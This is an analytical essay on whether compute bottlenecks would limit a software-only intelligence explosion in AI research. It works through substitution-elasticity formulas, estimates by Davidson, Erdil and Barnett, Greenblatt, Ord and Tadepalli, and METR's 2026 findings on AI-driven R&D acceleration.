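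AI researchers find out what works largely by training models and measuring the results, which takes compute. A company with a fixed stock of chips might run a million AI researchers, but they would have to share those chips for their experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a note by Davidson, states this objection with a formula that economists use to model production:

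pace = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ).

K is compute and L is research labour. Both start at 1, so the pace of software progress also starts at 1. The substitution parameter ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is 0, the pace equals the square root of K × L, so enough labour can produce any pace. If ρ is negative and K is fixed, the pace has a maximum, however much labour is added.

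If ρ = −0.2, the compute term stays at ½ because compute is fixed at 1. As labour grows, L^−0.2 shrinks towards zero, and so does the labour term. The sum of the two terms therefore approaches ½, which gives 32 when raised to the power of −5. Even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could speed up software progress by at most a factor of 32 relative to the start.

| Labour, as a multiple of the start | Pace at ρ = −0.4 | Pace at ρ = −0.2 | Pace at ρ = 0 |
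|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 100,000 | 5.5 | 20 | 316 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | No maximum |

Davidson thinks that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, and that its exact value makes little difference until labour has grown by about 5 orders of magnitude. It seems to matter sooner, since in the table the pace with 1,000 times the labour is already three times higher at ρ = 0 than at −0.2.

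A pace of 32 may not be enough to reach the ceiling, because the formula leaves out that improvements get harder to find. With the simulation's median inputs and research effort held at its maximum, each doubling of software efficiency takes 19% longer than the one before. If a company had unlimited AI labour from the first day, and its first doubling took 3 days instead of 3 months, it would complete 18 doublings in the first year. Completing 44, the nearer of the two ceilings in the worked example, would take more than 80 years.

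### Would an explosion end within one order of magnitude?

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that a software-only explosion would stop much earlier than that. They think an explosion would be about as likely as not if research needed only researchers' effort, but they expect research to need experiments too. They cite an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing, and write that this is already low enough for the explosion to stop after less than a tenfold improvement.

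The elasticity equals 1/(1 − ρ), so an elasticity of 0.7 means a ρ of −0.43 and a maximum pace of about 5. Erdil and Barnett don't explain how they get from there to one order of magnitude, and Davidson wasn't sure how they did. One possible derivation uses the simulation's median inputs, which imply that progress accelerates only while 1% more labour adds at least 0.42% to research output. At the start it adds 0.5%, but this figure falls as labour becomes plentiful. It drops below 0.42% once labour has grown 2.2-fold at an elasticity of 0.7, or 5.4-fold at ρ = −0.2, both well under one order of magnitude.

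ASARA would multiply research labour at least 900-fold as soon as a company deployed it. If the equal weights describe AI research just before that, progress would jump to a faster pace and then immediately start to slow, unless ρ was above about −0.05. If returns to research (r) were 2.5 instead of 1.2, progress would accelerate for any ρ above −0.2.

Davidson's favoured range for ρ includes values that would prevent acceleration. He gives a 10–40% chance that software improvements could raise effective training compute by at least 5 orders of magnitude in under a year without more hardware.

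Erdil and Barnett offer two other pieces of evidence. Of the kinds of software they compared, AI has had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest progress, each about 3- to 4-fold a year. Researchers in many fields have also automated much of their programming without any explosion in scientific progress. Erdil and Barnett concede that all this evidence is of low quality, but they would treat a software-only explosion as unlikely by default. Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* makes the same objection about experiments and also cites a shortage of real-world data.

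Manufacturing is an odd basis for estimates about an AI company, though. Davidson points out that economists usually estimate ρ from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of 2, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also cover only the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer or faster. In a survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be 6 times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. That speed-up alone would exceed the maximum that the manufacturing estimate allows.

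### Evidence from AI companies

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated the elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The method relies on how companies respond to prices. When researchers' pay doubles relative to the price of compute, a company minimizing its costs will more than double its compute per researcher if compute can easily replace researchers, but won't change the ratio if it needs the two in fixed proportions.

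They first used all research compute as the input and found an elasticity of 2.58, which means that compute and labour replace each other easily and the pace of research has no maximum. They then assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest models, estimated the number of such experiments by dividing research compute by training compute, and found an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

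An elasticity below 1 would practically rule out an explosion in their model. Progress could then accelerate without limit only if each improvement made the next one easier to find, in which case a constant number of human researchers could set off an explosion without AI.

Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu assumed, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024, that research compute was a third of training compute at every company in every year. The number of frontier experiments is therefore constant in their data, and training compute appears on both sides of the second regression. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. The first estimate fell to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10, when they calculated the price of compute differently. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, and with equal weights it would mean a maximum pace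 of about 300.

The gap between 2.58 and zero reflects a disagreement about what researchers can learn from small experiments. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. The number of experiments would then grow along with the number of researchers, which would ease the bottleneck. But the company's best models also improve, so the number of experiments it can run at their scale stays the same.

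Davidson doubts that researchers need so many experiments at the frontier. Over the past decade, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments has fallen, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. But some of the largest past gains show up only at larger scale, and small experiments could miss them.

### The lab with an abacus

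The formula is symmetric in its two inputs, so it also limits how much extra compute can help a fixed number of researchers. Ryan Greenblatt used this to argue against the formula in a reply to Davidson. He imagined a world where AI companies had all their present staff, but their only compute was one person with an abacus. Someone in that world who set both inputs to 1 and ρ to −0.5 would conclude that modern GPUs could make AI progress at most four times as fast, which is absurd.

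Davidson answered that the equal weights make sense only where neither input is already a severe bottleneck. In the abacus world, another researcher would clearly be worth almost nothing. Real AI companies pay very high salaries for talent and also want more chips, so both inputs must still be valuable.

He was more impressed by a historical version of the argument. Greenblatt estimates that since AlexNet in 2012, compute for AI experiments has grown by about 8 OOMs and research labour by 3 or 4. If the two inputs are balanced now, they can't have been balanced then. With ρ at −0.4 and labour up by 3 OOMs, the formula implies that doubling the number of researchers in 2012 would have sped up progress by less than 1%. Davidson agreed that this counts against low values of ρ. The argument is weaker if the scarce input is near-frontier experiments, because their number has changed much less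 than raw compute.

Greenblatt also imagines a company that has OpenAI's chips but is staffed by aliens who think ten times more slowly than OpenAI's staff, and whose best members are only as good as OpenAI's median employee. He expects it would make progress perhaps ten times more slowly than OpenAI. It would then be a strange coincidence if staff better than OpenAI's by the same margin hardly sped up progress. Davidson called this probably the strongest argument against the version with near-frontier experiments, though not a decisive one.

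I think these replies make a maximum pace of 5 or 6 hard to believe. They are much weaker against a maximum of 100, which would still slow research long before a distant ceiling did.

### Greenblatt's even odds

Greenblatt estimates a roughly 50% chance that a software-only explosion is feasible, meaning one that delivers more than 500 times as much effective compute as the existing trend would, or about five years of algorithmic progress. A 500-fold gain is 2.7 orders of magnitude, which is below all but the lowest of the published ceilings.

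He starts from recent growth rates. Compute has grown about 4-fold a year and research labour about 1.6-fold, after a discount for duplicated work. Together they have made algorithms 3 to 4 times as efficient each year. He guesses that researchers with a tenth of their compute would work 2.5 times more slowly. Since 10^0.4 is about 2.5, this gives compute an exponent of 0.4 and leaves 0.6 for labour.

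A reader corrected Greenblatt's first calculation from these figures. In continuous terms, research input has grown by 0.4 × ln 4 + 0.6 × ln 1.6, or 0.84 a year, and efficiency by ln 3.5, or 1.25. Each 1% of extra input has therefore brought 1.5% more efficiency. When compute is fixed, only labour can grow, and its weight in research input is 0.6, so each 1% of extra labour brings 0.9% more efficiency. Progress accelerates only if that figure is above 1%. If algorithms improve 4-fold a year instead of 3.5-fold, it is 0.99%.

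Greenblatt accepted the correction, but better training methods also make AI researchers smarter. He had estimated that doubling algorithmic efficiency is worth 1.1 doublings of labour, while Davidson estimates about 2. Davidson's figure would raise the result from 0.9 to 1.8. After their exchange, Greenblatt changed his probability estimate to about 60%.

This calculation can't settle the dispute with Erdil and Barnett, because its fixed exponents of 0.4 and 0.6 correspond to ρ = 0, which already assumes there is no maximum pace. Greenblatt does consider how little compute each AI researcher would get. If a company uses 20% of its compute to run them, each has only four times as much for experiments as for its own thinking. Better algorithms would reduce the compute needed for many experiments at the same rate as they increased the number of researchers. The compute needed for training runs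 from scratch would probably fall more slowly, so researchers would have to use smaller runs. He thinks this matters but wouldn't stop progress for a substantial number of OOMs.

### The time around the loop

Research also takes time, even with plenty of compute. An AI system has to design its successor, train it and put it to work before the successor can improve anything. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time, and shows that it determines whether growth can approach infinity in a finite time, as the simplest models predict when r is above 1.

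Improvement comes in rounds that each add a finite amount, rather than being continuous as it is in those models. If every round takes at least a day, for example, only finitely many fit into a year, so capability at the end of the year is finite however much each round adds. Growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the rounds get shorter fast enough for infinitely many to fit.

Ord illustrates this with a model that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, in which AI takes over the work of making computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total time approaches four years, by which point there have been infinitely many doublings. The total stays finite only if the doubling times shrink fast enough. If they were 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, a million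 doublings would take about 14 years, and the total would keep growing without limit.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but it will soon run out of useful changes unless the model itself improves, and designing a better pre-training run takes months. He therefore finds the following sequence plausible:

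1. Human researchers drive steady exponential progress.
2. AI takes over more of the work and each round gets shorter, so the growth rate itself rises.
3. Rounds approach their minimum length, and progress settles into a much faster exponential.
4. Software nears its ceiling, and the curve flattens.

A minimum generation time rules out infinite growth, but software could still reach a ceiling. Suppose each round makes software 50% more efficient. Monthly rounds would raise efficiency 130-fold (2.1 OOMs) in a year, while weekly rounds would raise it by 9 OOMs, enough to reach the ceiling in many of the published estimates. But the weekly case assumes that gains stay at 50% per round, which would require research effort to keep growing as improvements became harder to find.

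### Efficiency and capability both have to improve

Davidson and Houlden start with AI that can do all AI research. In Tadepalli's model, AI takes over the research gradually but never completely. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much of that work it does per unit of runtime compute.

The tasks depend on one another, so improvements in efficiency can't replace improvements in capability, or vice versa. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks ever faster but then waits for people to do the rest. If AI only becomes capable of more tasks, the same chips have to cover all of them, so each task gets less compute.

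Tadepalli estimates a return for each, similar to r, and both returns have to be above 1 for an explosion. For efficiency, he divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research staff. Efficiency grows at a continuous rate of 0.92 a year (about 2.5-fold) and research staff at 0.86 (about 2.4-fold), so the return is 1.07.

Tadepalli measures capability by time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. Time horizons measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work that still needs people. After removing the part of the trend that came from growing compute, he gets a return of 3.45.

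All these inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli drew them at random 200,000 times. An explosion occurs in 49% of the draws, and efficiency has the lower return in 80%. He says the 49% is not a probability, because he chose the ranges to span the published evidence and much of that evidence is weak.

The efficiency figure affects the result most. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produce an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. That figure, 0.92, is a weighted average of four estimates that range from 0.09 to 1.17. The lowest counts only improvements that don't depend on scale, which may be the closest match for a company with fixed chips. Using it alone would give a return of 0.1. If Tadepalli had left it out and split its weight between the other two training estimates, the return would have been 1.24.

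The model doesn't include compute for experiments. Tadepalli mentions a broader measure of research input that does, and that grows at 1.15 a year. Dividing by that figure would lower the return on efficiency to 0.8.

The model has no ceiling either. Efficiency can rise forever without slowing relative to the underlying technology, and Tadepalli defines an explosion by what happens as that technology improves indefinitely. The 49% therefore concerns whether progress would accelerate if past relationships held, not how far it would go.

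### The acceleration of 2026

There is now direct evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data and interviews gathered over eleven weeks at the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores of Anthropic's models on an index of benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including models from other developers lowers the figure to 1.4. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

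The assessment mostly covers tasks with clear answers, and METR notes that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence it found most informative. Still, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

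A doubled pace of progress is consistent with most views about compute bottlenecks. Suppose software used to supply half of Anthropic's progress and compute still contributes as much as before. Software progress must then have tripled for the total to double. By the production formula with compute held fixed, that would take 9 times as much research labour at ρ = 0, 12 times as much at −0.2 and 22 times as much at −0.4. Nobody can yet measure AI's labour contribution precisely enough to tell which of these values is right. Anthropic's compute was also growing throughout, so its researchers never faced the shortage sceptics have in mind. The doubled pace does count against the most pessimistic values, since at ρ = −1 software progress could never more than double, however much labour was added.

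We also can't tell from the pace of progress how much headroom is left. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no strong diminishing returns, which makes it less likely that software is already close to its ceiling. But the simulated runs with 44 and 88 doublings of headroom were almost indistinguishable for the first three months.

Mowshowitz says METR's findings led many people to expect advanced AI sooner. He puts the present speed-up several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*. On a naive extrapolation, he writes, full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds ever better AI, could be less than a year away. He also acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or that research could hit a bottleneck.

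That extrapolation is about when AI might take over its own improvement, not how far software could then go. It is compatible with a ceiling only slightly above the level of the best human researchers or one 10 orders of magnitude higher. Companies are also still buying chips, so the expected progress doesn't all have to come from software.
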